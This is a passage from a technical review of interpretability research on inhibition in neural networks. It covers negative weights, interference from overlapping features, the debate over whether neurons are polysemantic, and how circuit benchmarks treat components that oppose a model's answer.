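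At each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect the concept from the activations. Its score was highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when the prompt prohibited it, and lowest when the prompt didn't mention it. Excluding responses that broke the rule, the probe's average score at the last position was up to 0.278 higher with a direct ban than with no mention of the concept. This difference was largest at layer 3 and faded in later layers, whereas the score stayed high when the prompt asked for the concept.

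Averaging the activations over all positions gave a much larger difference, up to 0.632, which persisted through most of the model. But the largest value came at layer 1, where the probe may be detecting little more than the words "white bear" in the instruction. Banning a description is a useful control because the instruction never names the concept. This also raised the score, by up to 0.529, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT gave similar results. However, the description could raise the score by identifying the concept, even if the model doesn't return to it while writing.

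The model never used the forbidden words in its output when told not to, compared with 10% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the concept. Its responses were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than responses to the context alone, with a difference in similarity of 0.012.

These results are evidence against the idea that the instruction removes the concept from the model's activations altogether, but the concept's features may still be inhibited where the model predicts its next word. The fading at the last position could occur because later layers inhibit those features or because they stop passing on information that the response doesn't need. Some persistence is likely in either case, since a copy-suppressing head, for example, can attend to a forbidden word only if the model still represents it. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational. Deciding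 between these explanations would require removing the instruction's effect on particular features and seeing whether the forbidden word returns.

### One representation of "not" in several languages

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) intervened on a representation of negation. They collected pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that differed only in whether the verb was negated. For each language, they averaged the difference in activations between the negated and positive sentences over 150 pairs to get a direction for "not".

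They then added or subtracted a multiple of this direction while a model read a new sentence to translate. An intervention counted as successful if it added or removed the negation and preserved the rest of the meaning. Across six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they successfully added negation to 60% to 99% of sentences, depending on the model and language, and removed it from 74.5% to 100%. Random directions almost never worked.

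The direction from English sentences also worked on the other languages, adding negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removing it in 77% to 99%. In the three models studied with sparse autoencoders, a single feature was enough to control negation across languages.

One fixed vector can negate any sentence in translation because a translator only has to express the negation in the target language, so the "not" feature can promote much the same words whatever the verb is. Completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" requires the model to work out which animals remain once amphibians are excluded, so "not" cannot be a fixed term in the sum for that prompt.

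In 44 cases, a model translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling" instead of "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want". Here the representation of "not" combines with a particular verb to select a single word, as the construction hypothesis would suggest. Suppression could also contribute, by lowering "want" when the sentence is negated. The study measured only the finished translations, so it shows that the "not" feature affects the output but not whether it inhibits other features. A good first test would be to switch on the single features the study identified and record which later features become less active.

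## Negative weights as a remedy for overlapping features

A model may lower the score of "Beijing" because it has already listed Beijing, but many negative weights may have no such reason that one can put into words. A model with more features than dimensions has to let their directions overlap, so whatever reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference could produce negative weights in two ways. A weight may be a by-product of where training happened to place two directions, or it may be a correction that subtracts what one feature wrongly adds to the readout of another. Either way, the weight would not express a fact about the things the features stand for.

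### Two features on one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied interference in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a network small enough to work through by hand. It compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector, h, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b gives each output a bias. The informal Anthropic note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) points out that this network is also a very simple circuit, which copies each feature from input to output. Combining the two steps gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so WᵀW contains the weight from every feature to every output. If the directions have length 1, a feature's weight to its own output is 1, and its weight to any other output is the overlap (the dot product) of the two directions.

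Suppose there are two features, A and B, but h has only one dimension. The network can store A as +1 and B as −1, with no bias, so that h = A − B.

| A | B | h | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model recovers either feature exactly when it occurs alone, because ReLU sets the other output's negative total to zero. If both features occur at full strength, both outputs are zero.

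When features A and B are placed in opposite directions along one dimension, the average error depends on how often both are on. If each is on with probability p, independently of the other, both are on with probability p². The squared error is then 2, so the average error is 2p². The alternative is to use the whole dimension for A and always output B's average value, which has an average error of p(1 − p). Opposite placement has the lower error whenever p is below one third. If each feature is on 1% of the time, opposite placement has an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.0099, about 50 times smaller.

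The weight from A to B's output is −1, equal in magnitude to the weight from B itself. Yet A is not evidence against B, and a network with two dimensions would set this weight to zero. The negative weight here is therefore the interference itself, in its least harmful form, rather than something that cancels interference. With an overlap of +1, B's output would be 1 on every input that contained only A, and ReLU would not remove this error.

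### How correlations in the data arrange features

If q is the probability that both features are on, the error of opposite placement is 2q. Two features that never occur together can therefore share a dimension without error. If they always occur together, opposite placement is the worst choice, and the network should point both in the same direction. With a weight of 0.71 for each, h is 1.41 when both are on, and both outputs are 1.

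The networks that Elhage and Hume's team trained tended to place anti-correlated features in opposite directions and correlated features at right angles, or in neighbouring directions if there wasn't enough room. Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders likewise put two features in nearly opposite directions far more often when the features didn't occur together in the training data.

Olah and colleagues studied the weights this produces on a larger scale, using two sets of 100 features. Each input contained two random features from one set and none from the other. After training, the weights between the sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative, although the network's only task was to copy its input. As with Monday and Tuesday, features from the two sets never appeared together, so these weights don't show that either set suppresses the other.

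Some of these weights can still be useful. Suppose features A₁ and A₂ from the first set are active, and their directions overlap with that of B, from the second set, by +0.3 and −0.5. B's total is −0.2, so its output is correctly zero. Without the negative weight, B would wrongly output 0.3. A weight that exists only because two directions happen to overlap can therefore still correct an error, but finding out whether it does requires measuring its effect on the network's error.

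Olah and colleagues note that placing features A and B opposite each other also saves weights, because a later step that has to double both can use a single weight of 2.

### Inhibition in proportion to overlap

Corrections have a longer history. Sparse coding, a field that grew up around models of vision, describes an input as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Rozell, Johnson and colleagues (2008) proposed a network for this called the locally competitive algorithm, in which units for overlapping elements inhibit one another. The inhibition follows from the goal alone. One looks for activities a, none of them negative, that reconstruct the input x from directions f while keeping the total activity low:

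error = ½‖x − Σ aₖfₖ‖² + λ Σ aₖ

Setting the derivative with respect to one activity, aⱼ, to zero gives (for directions of length 1)

aⱼ = fⱼ·x − Σ (fⱼ·fₖ)aₖ − λ

where the sum runs over all the other units, and aⱼ is zero if the right-hand side is negative. The first term is how well the input matches the unit's own direction. The second is inhibition from every other active unit, with a weight equal to the overlap of the two directions. The constant λ works as a threshold. In the algorithm, each unit's state drifts toward the value this equation requires, and the units keep adjusting to one another until they settle.

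If two directions have an overlap of 0.6 and λ is zero, an input equal to the first direction gives the first unit a match of 1 and the second a match of 0.6, although the second unit's feature is absent. The first unit then sends −0.6 to the second, which settles at zero. If both features are present, each unit has a match of 1.6, sends −0.6 to the other, and settles at 1. The inhibition handles both cases correctly, whereas the one-dimensional network lost both features when they coincided.

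In the toy model, the weight between two features equals their overlap, so opposite directions produce negative weights. In the locally competitive algorithm, the weight is minus the overlap, so similar directions inhibit each other and opposite ones excite each other. This difference gives a way to distinguish the two accounts. If negative weights in a language model are mostly by-products, they should join features whose directions point away from each other. If they are mostly corrections, they should join features that would otherwise be confused, such as two breeds of dog.

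A transformer can't run the algorithm as it stands, because features in the same layer can't inhibit one another and their outputs don't feed back into that layer. It could do something similar by tilting the direction a feature's detector reads along. Suppose the first feature writes along (1, 0) and the second along (0.6, 0.8). If the second feature's detector also reads along (0.6, 0.8), it gets 0.6 from the first feature. If it reads along (0, 1.25) instead, it still gets 1 from its own feature but 0 from the first.

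When the correction exactly cancels S's overlap with T, the virtual weight is zero rather than negative. An edge in an attribution graph already sums the linear routes between two features, so a large negative edge from S to T is more than S would need to cancel its own overlap with T. The edge could still be a correction if it offsets something that other features tend to add whenever S is active, but those features should then be identifiable in the graph.

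### Using a bias instead

A network can also offset positive overlap by giving each output a negative bias. When Olah and colleagues trained toy models whose features were each active a quarter of the time, the features formed pentagons, with five directions sharing two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81, and ReLU sets the resulting negative outputs to zero.

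With directions of length 1, a single feature active at 1 would give both of its neighbours an output of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 reduces those outputs to zero but also lowers the active feature's output to 0.69. Longer directions can correct this. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature active at 1 has an output of 1 and its neighbours' outputs stay at zero. But a feature active at 0.5 has an output of only 0.28, because the bias subtracts 0.45 regardless of the feature's strength.

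The output can be badly wrong when two features are active at once. If two features 144 degrees apart are both active at 1, their sum points along the feature halfway between them. The output is then 0.45 for that inactive feature and zero for the two active ones.

Inhibitory weights could avoid such mistakes, since their effect depends on which features are active. But separate inhibition between all pairs of 1,000 features would take nearly a million weights, while a bias takes only one number per feature and reduces weak interference from any source. If only a few features are ever active together, the bias is usually enough. Olah and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in a model whose features were each active 0.1% of the time. The feature directions formed no regular shapes, but none of the interference weights exceeded a certain ceiling. Once a bias removes everything below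 some level, there is little to gain from making small overlaps smaller.

Interference alone doesn't imply that a model needs inhibition between features, because thresholds can filter out much of the interference without adding negative edges.

### Telling accidental weights from meaningful ones

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's weights and those of an ideal version with room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the network's error.

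In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the only meaningful weights are those from each feature to itself. Two copies of the model, trained from different random starts, both had clearly positive meaningful weights, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The meaningful weights in this model are also the largest, so size alone was enough to identify them. A network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, trained to imitate a random circuit, provided a harder case. Its meaningful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights no longer separated the two kinds.

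Neither definition is practical for a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections and each would need its own test. The note therefore compares substitutes that need less computation: the size of the weight, its average effect, its average effect weighted by how active the target is, and how often it has any effect. The note describes the results as promising but all of its contents as preliminary.

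The copying circuit has no meaningful negative weights, and the random circuit's weights all lie between 0 and 1, so every negative weight in the trained networks comes from compression. The experiments can therefore show how readily compression produces negative weights, but they can't show whether a score that takes little compute would identify a real inhibitor. The score weighted by the target's activity also has the weakness with inhibition that Ameisen's team had already acknowledged.

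### Interference weights in a working language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the second definition to a one-layer transformer trained on English text and computer code. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. The table of direct weights from each current token to each next token has 16.8 million entries, but it is the product of two matrices with only 2.1 million numbers between them, so the entries can't all vary independently. Tokens can be interpreted without a sparse autoencoder, so badly chosen features can't explain the interference here.

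The model correctly predicts "E" as the last piece of "ACETYLCHOLINE", after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It does little harm only because other parts of the model suppress "utions".

Turner's team scored weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to a token with probability p, effectiveness is

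½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source. If s is 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00045. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.031, about 70 times as much. The square removes the sign of w, so the same applies to suppression: a strong push against a word that had no chance anyway scores close to zero.

Attribution graphs leave out inhibitors that reduce their target's activation to zero. For weights that lead to features, Turner and colleagues include these inhibitors by recomputing the target's activation without each weight and crediting that weight with the difference.

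They scored all 331 million virtual weights in the model. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from 3.38. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones. Most large effects therefore serve a purpose, even though the largest weights often do not.

Negative weights accounted for 1.59 of the total effectiveness, or about 31%, and positive weights for 3.62. The negative share would be much smaller if negative weights were mostly leftovers with no effect. But effectiveness also includes harmful effects, so this share doesn't show how much of the suppression is useful.

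Negative weights clearly remedy overlap for one language model feature, which fires on line breaks inside lists of declarations in code, such as the fields of a Java class. The weight from the line-break token to this feature is positive but weak. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but they have little net effect because two routes from position to the feature nearly cancel. Attention to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");" excites the feature, but it receives about as much of this input on spaces and tabs as on line breaks. Strong negative weights from the space and tab tokens separate these cases by raising the amount of attention input needed to activate the feature. These inhibitory weights are among the feature's most helpful.

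This inhibition acts as a logical exception of the form "A and not B" ("in a list of declarations, and not at a space"), rather than as a correction for overlapping directions. Many of the feature's other weights do nothing, so the same feature has both meaningful and accidental weights.

A one-layer model can't show how common each kind is in other models. It has only one set of features, so no feature can inhibit another, and it has no later layer to correct errors from an earlier one, even if such corrections are common in other language models.

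### Training features to overlap less

If interference causes much of the inhibition, reducing the overlap between features should make some of it unnecessary. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (*Superposition Without Interference?*, 2026) built a model that could be used to check this, although their aim was to make interventions cleaner. They took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, and trained it further with a penalty on overlap. They then fixed the features' directions, inserted the autoencoder into the model so that all information had to pass through it, and trained the rest of the model to adapt to it.

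Some overlap is unavoidable. When features greatly outnumber the m dimensions they share, their average squared overlap is at least about 1/m (the Welch bound). Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the typical overlap can't fall below about 0.02, which is negligible for a single pair. The autoencoder allows only 20 active features at a time. If their overlaps with an absent feature had random signs, together they would change its readout by about √20 × 0.02 = 0.09, compared with a readout of 1 for a feature that is present.

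The directions became nearly orthogonal only with the penalty, and the model did just as well with it on grade-school mathematics problems. When Miller and colleagues swapped the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model worked through a problem about Aquaman's letters and still got the right answer, 624 pages. Across 12 features for first names, stronger penalties made such swaps more reliable, as their analysis predicts, because changing one feature by δ shifts another's readout by δ times the overlap.

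At least on one narrow kind of text, the model didn't need the larger overlaps it started with. One could test whether it needed the accompanying inhibition by training a transcoder for a layer after the autoencoder, once with the penalty and once without it. If negative weights there mostly counteract interference, they should shrink as the overlap does, whereas inhibition that encodes exceptions should stay about as strong. The comparison would have to account for the extra training on mathematics, which might change both.

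### Are neurons mixtures at all?

The case for interference grew partly out of polysemantic neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, fired for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, one of the researchers who made that example famous, withdrew his interpretation of it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts together.

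He now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) that it also fires for foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes inhibit it. This description changes the interpretation of the neuron's inhibition as well as its excitation. Negative weights from curves make sense if the neuron detects V shapes, though they would look arbitrary, and might be attributed to interference, if it detected cats and cars.

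Cammarata's larger claim is about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, which leaves 2% to 4% that he doesn't yet understand. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and neurons in gated models can use both. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

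He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Hamblin's maximally tense images, which suggested a lot of interference in deep layers, came from the original InceptionV1. If its deep layers were messy because the architecture trained badly, that result may have little bearing on newer networks.

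Other groups have reported similar results, and their work went beyond labeling neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they take part in. They found that most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though they accept that some are polysemantic.

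*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), which came out of an Anthropic fellowship, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the prediction both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It responds to two unrelated topics, computer security and the Bible, but has the same effect on the output in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because it does not rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts in different contexts.

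### Objections to the new estimates

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times reported a further worry that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron could have another role in combination with other neurons. This worry applies especially to inhibition, because a description of what makes a neuron fire doesn't show which later neurons it inhibits.

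Cammarata concedes that his percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on the cutoff, especially on how many weak activations are included. The cutoff matters for the interference explanation because interference should appear mainly as weak activations. In the pentagon without a bias, a feature that was present had an output of 1 and its absent neighbours had outputs of 0.31. An audit that looked only at outputs above 0.5 would find no mixing.

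Tigges and colleagues offer some evidence that the weak activations don't matter much. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%. It would probably have risen more if the model relied on huge numbers of small corrections. However, strong activations can also carry corrections, as can the thresholds, which the experiment didn't change.

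The figure also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Interference depends on the number rather than the share, and on the width of the residual stream, because every active neuron adds a small overlap to what the others read. The post does not test the 90% estimate, but inneratom-ai plans to do so next.

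### What clean neurons would mean for negative weights

If Cammarata is right that unrelated features rarely share a neuron, there is much less support for the version of the interference explanation in which negative weights into a neuron exist to keep such features apart. Nanda's glossary entry, quoted in the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, has the same implication. Nanda writes that a layer with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, so a layer without polysemantic neurons can't have more features than neurons.

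Neurons in GPT-2 XL would overlap in the residual stream even if each had one main meaning. The model has 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. All of the model's neurons read from and write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. No more than 1,600 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another, and by the Welch bound the typical overlap is at least 0.025. If 1,000 neurons were active at equal strength, with overlaps of random sign, their combined effect on the readout of another neuron would be about √1,000 × 0.025 = 0.8, nearly as large as the signal itself. Some of this overlap will be between related neurons, where it may do no harm. Thresholds, negative weights or some other mechanism must deal with the rest.

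Counting poles also misses the arrangement described at the start of this section, in which a neuron stores feature A as positive activation and an unrelated feature B as negative activation. Each pole represents one feature, so the audit would record two clean units, even though the features cancel when they occur together. Cammarata's estimate is therefore compatible with a network that stores many unrelated features as opposites. One could check by measuring how often a neuron's two poles have related meanings and how often both features occur in the same text.

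None of these studies was designed to determine what individual negative weights are for, but neurons with known meanings would make that easier. One could remove a single negative connection between two such neurons and search a large body of text for places where the second neuron now fires. If it fires on text unrelated to its meaning, the connection was correcting interference. If it fires on near misses, as the line-break feature presumably would at spaces and tabs, the connection encodes an exception. If nothing changes on a few hundred million tokens, the connection was probably an accident of the geometry, like the weight from "IN" to "utions".

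## Comparing the weight of suppression and promotion

Language models use inhibition to suppress words, switch off default responses and encode exceptions. It is less clear whether inhibition is as central to their computation as promotion, in which contributions add up in favour of an answer. A network needs some way to subtract, but a single negative weight can be enough. Equal importance could mean that a model has about as many negative connections as positive ones, that the negative ones change its predictions as much, or that removing them would harm its performance as much. Counting connections seems the easiest of these checks, but the count often depends on a reference point that the researcher chooses, because the reference point determines which contributions are negative.

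### What softmax hides

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no", both with logits of 0. If a component raises "yes" by 2, the logits become (2, 0). If it lowers "no" by 2 instead, they become (0, −2). Either way, "yes" gets a probability of 88%, because adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number:

e^(z₁ + c) / (e^(z₁ + c) + e^(z₂ + c)) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

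The logit difference between two candidate answers can't distinguish promotion from suppression, because raising one answer's logit has the same effect on the difference as lowering the other's by the same amount.

The two cases differ once there is a third token, "maybe". Raising "yes" by 2 gives "yes" 79% and the other two tokens 11% each. Lowering "no" by 2 gives "yes" and "maybe" 47% each and "no" 6%. The second case can still be described as promoting "yes" and "maybe" equally, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "lowers one token" is a much simpler description than "raises 49,999 tokens". Measuring each logit relative to the vocabulary average reflects this, since the lowered token falls by almost exactly 2 and the others hardly move.

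The vocabulary average is not the only reasonable reference point. For small changes,

change in log probability of a token ≈ change in its logit − average change in all logits, weighted by probability

Suppose "Italy" has a probability of 60% and "France" has 40%, and a component adds 1 to the logit for "Italy" and 2 to the logit for "France". The component promotes "Italy" by about 1 relative to the vocabulary average, but the probability of "Italy" falls to 36% because the logit for "France" rises more. Whether the component promotes or suppresses "Italy" therefore depends on whether "Italy" is compared with all words or only with the likely alternatives, and researchers have to state which comparison they are using.

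The softmax inside each attention head creates the same ambiguity. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive how a small change in one position's attention score affects the output. Their formula is equivalent to

effect = attention weight × (effect of this position's value − attention-weighted average of all the values' effects)

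If a head divides its attention equally between two positions whose values support the answer by 1 and 3, the average support is 2, and the effect of the first position's attention score is 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. Attending more to the first position therefore weakens the answer, even though that position's value supports it. If both values support the answer equally, the effect of either score is zero, because any attention that one position loses goes to the other. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they tested.

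Inhibition between features is less ambiguous, because a feature's threshold is at a fixed point. Adding a constant to the totals of all features would activate some that had been silent, and so would change what the model does. One can still rewrite inhibition by feature A as promotion by its absence:

−4A = 4(1 − A) − 4

But a model that worked this way would need a unit that is active whenever A is absent, and researchers can check whether it has one.

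### Zero, average or another prompt

Ablation raises a similar problem because the researcher has to choose a replacement for the component's output. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the answer's logit for each unit of activation. Its activation is 1 on the prompt under study, 3 on average, and 0.5 on a similar prompt with a different answer.

| Replacement activation | Neuron's contribution before | Contribution after | Effect credited to the neuron |
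|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Value on the other prompt | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

A neuron can promote an answer compared with being absent but hold it back compared with its usual behaviour. Arora and colleagues use two versions of their attribution score that can differ in this way. One multiplies a neuron's activation by its effect per unit of activation, and the other multiplies the difference between its activations on two prompts by that effect.

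Replacing a component's output with zero can also give different results in models that make identical predictions. In a model with bias terms, one could add a constant vector to a component's output and subtract it from a later bias. The predictions would stay the same, but the measured effect of zeroing the output could change sign. Replacing the output with an average or with its value on another prompt would give the same effect as before, because the constant appears in both the original output and the replacement.

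It matters less for sparse features whether an activation is replaced with zero or with its average. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, with a strength of 4, its average activation is 0.004, so the two replacements give nearly the same result. The results differ more for attention heads and dense neurons, which are active on most tokens.

### One axis or two features

Most sparse autoencoders allow only activations of zero or above, which can make features appear to oppose each other. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that such an autoencoder needs two features, one for each end, to represent a direction that has a meaning at both ends, such as male versus female. The two features will rarely be active together, and each will have a negative weight to anything that detects the other, much as if they suppressed each other.

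This can change the share of negative connections from none to half. Suppose an earlier and a later layer both represent the male–female axis, and the model simply carries the value from one to the other. A dictionary with signed activations needs one feature per layer and one connection, with a weight of +1. A non-negative dictionary needs two features per layer and four connections:

| Earlier feature | Weight to later "male" | Weight to later "female" |
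|---|---|---|
| "Male" | +1 | −1 |
| "Female" | −1 | +1 |

The model's computation is the same in both cases. As with Monday and Tuesday, the two negative weights have no effect unless something else activates their targets.

The usual version of the autoencoder keeps the k largest activations and discards negative ones. Zhu and colleagues' version keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, and sets the rest to zero. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

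The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on four language models. At most levels of sparsity, the signed version reconstructed the models' activations more accurately. It was also somewhat better for steering. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with signed features raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, while steering with the usual version raised it to 78.2. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.3% to 75.9% with signed features and to 75.2% with the usual version.

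The gain in reconstruction may not be reliable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the same method on a small language model and a vision model, and it reconstructed activations worse than the usual version in both. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results. It also notes that allowing negative values effectively doubles a dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. So better reconstruction with signed features doesn't prove that the model's own features are meaningful in both directions. A non-negative dictionary with twice as many features would be a fairer comparison.

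Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) avoid signed features in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They select the largest positive values so that each feature keeps one direction and one meaning. A signed feature could combine two unrelated meanings, just as a network with too few dimensions can store unrelated features in opposite directions.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each pole of a gated neuron as a separate feature. The two poles respond to nearly unrelated inputs but write in exactly opposite directions, so the neuron is best described as two features on the input side and one axis on the output side. If a text contains both inputs, their effects tend to cancel, which makes the opposition between the poles partly real.

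Transcoders partly reproduce this structure. Across 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features that closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these features typically account for about half or more of all feature activations. In one large transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the median matched neuron had two such features, roughly one for each sign. If one feature in such a pair pushes a later feature up, the other pushes it down, so half of the direct weights from the pair will be negative whatever the neuron does.

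### How circuit benchmarks treat components that oppose the answer

Comparing circuits avoids some of these problems because it measures effects on the output. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to explain how the model does a task. To test one, researchers leave the circuit unchanged and replace the values of everything else with those from a counterfactual prompt, which calls for a different answer. They then check how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

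*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that choosing the connections with the highest signed scores leaves out components such as GPT-2's negative name movers. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals: finding what helps a model perform a task, and finding everything that affects its performance. Their benchmark has a separate score for each.

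Both start from the same ratio, where m is the difference between the logits of the two answers:

f = (m of the circuit − m with everything replaced) ÷ (m of the full model − m with everything replaced)

If f is 1, the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f across these sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|, and lower is better.

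For CPR, they add connections in order of signed score, so those that oppose the answer come last. For CMD, they add connections in order of absolute score. Suppose a model has four connections, which contribute +3, −2.5, +2 and +1.5 to the answer's lead, for a total of 4. The table shows f for circuits of each size.

| Connections kept | Highest signed scores | Largest sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
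| 2 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving out the negative connection pushes f above 1, which improves CPR. When the circuit has three connections, including the negative one brings the circuit closer to the full model, which CMD is meant to reward. With only two, including the negative one makes the circuit much less like the full model, because the contributions that connection normally offsets are missing.

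Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, observed this problem in real circuits. Ranking by size selected too many negative connections, so they reserved a minimum share of each circuit for positive ones. On validation data, this lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 for GPT-2 on the name task, but raised it slightly, from 0.140 to 0.148, for Qwen2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had to tune the minimum, and the best value varied between models and tasks, so it isn't an estimate of how many of the model's connections are positive.

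In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on the competition that included this work, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) recommend CMD for explaining everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour. CMD is also better than CPR for studying inhibition, since a circuit can score very well on CPR with no negative components.

### What the overshoot measures

CPR can still roughly indicate how strong the opposition is. On the name task, the best general method in the original benchmark scored 1.85 for GPT-2, 2.08 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.20 for Gemma 2 2B. On average across circuit sizes, the circuits selected in Gemma therefore favored the right name more than three times as strongly as the full model did.

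Let P be the total contribution of the components that favour the answer and N the total of those that oppose it, both measured as changes from the counterfactual prompt. If contributions simply add up, a circuit with all the favourable components and none of the others has

f = P / (P − N), so N / P = 1 − 1/f

When f is 3.20, N is 69% of P. The other two scores give 52% for Llama and 46% for GPT-2. These percentages are only indicative because contributions aren't additive. Removing some components changes what the others do, as self-repair shows. If contributions were additive, the percentages would be underestimates, because CPR also averages in very small circuits and the full model, where f is always 1.

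Not every task shows an overshoot. On arithmetic, the same method scored 0.99 for Llama.

The estimate also depends on how well the method identifies negative components. Edin and colleagues' method, which corrects for attention self-repair and related effects, raised CPR from 1.16 to 2.47 for Qwen2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions. That would raise the estimate of N from 14% of P to 60%. Across all models and tasks, their method raised the average CPR from 1.56 to 2.13 but did about as well as the older method on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that it is better at telling negative contributions from positive ones, which would help with CPR but not with CMD, where the ranking ignores the sign.

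The score uses the difference between two logits, so even a perfect method would measure opposition to the answer rather than suppression specifically. A head that raises the logit for "John" lowers the score as much as a head that reduces the logit for "Mary" by the same amount.

### Counts of negative connections

There seems to be no published figure for the share of negative connections in a language model's circuits. Several studies have the necessary data but select or report it in ways that hide the sign.

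Arora and colleagues' circuit for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" contains 257 neurons. Each had to contribute at least 0.5% of the combined value of the five highest logits. A neuron with a negative contribution can't meet this threshold, so the absence of such neurons from the circuit isn't evidence that the model lacks them. The combined value also isn't measured relative to the other logits, so a neuron that raises every logit equally could pass without changing any probability.

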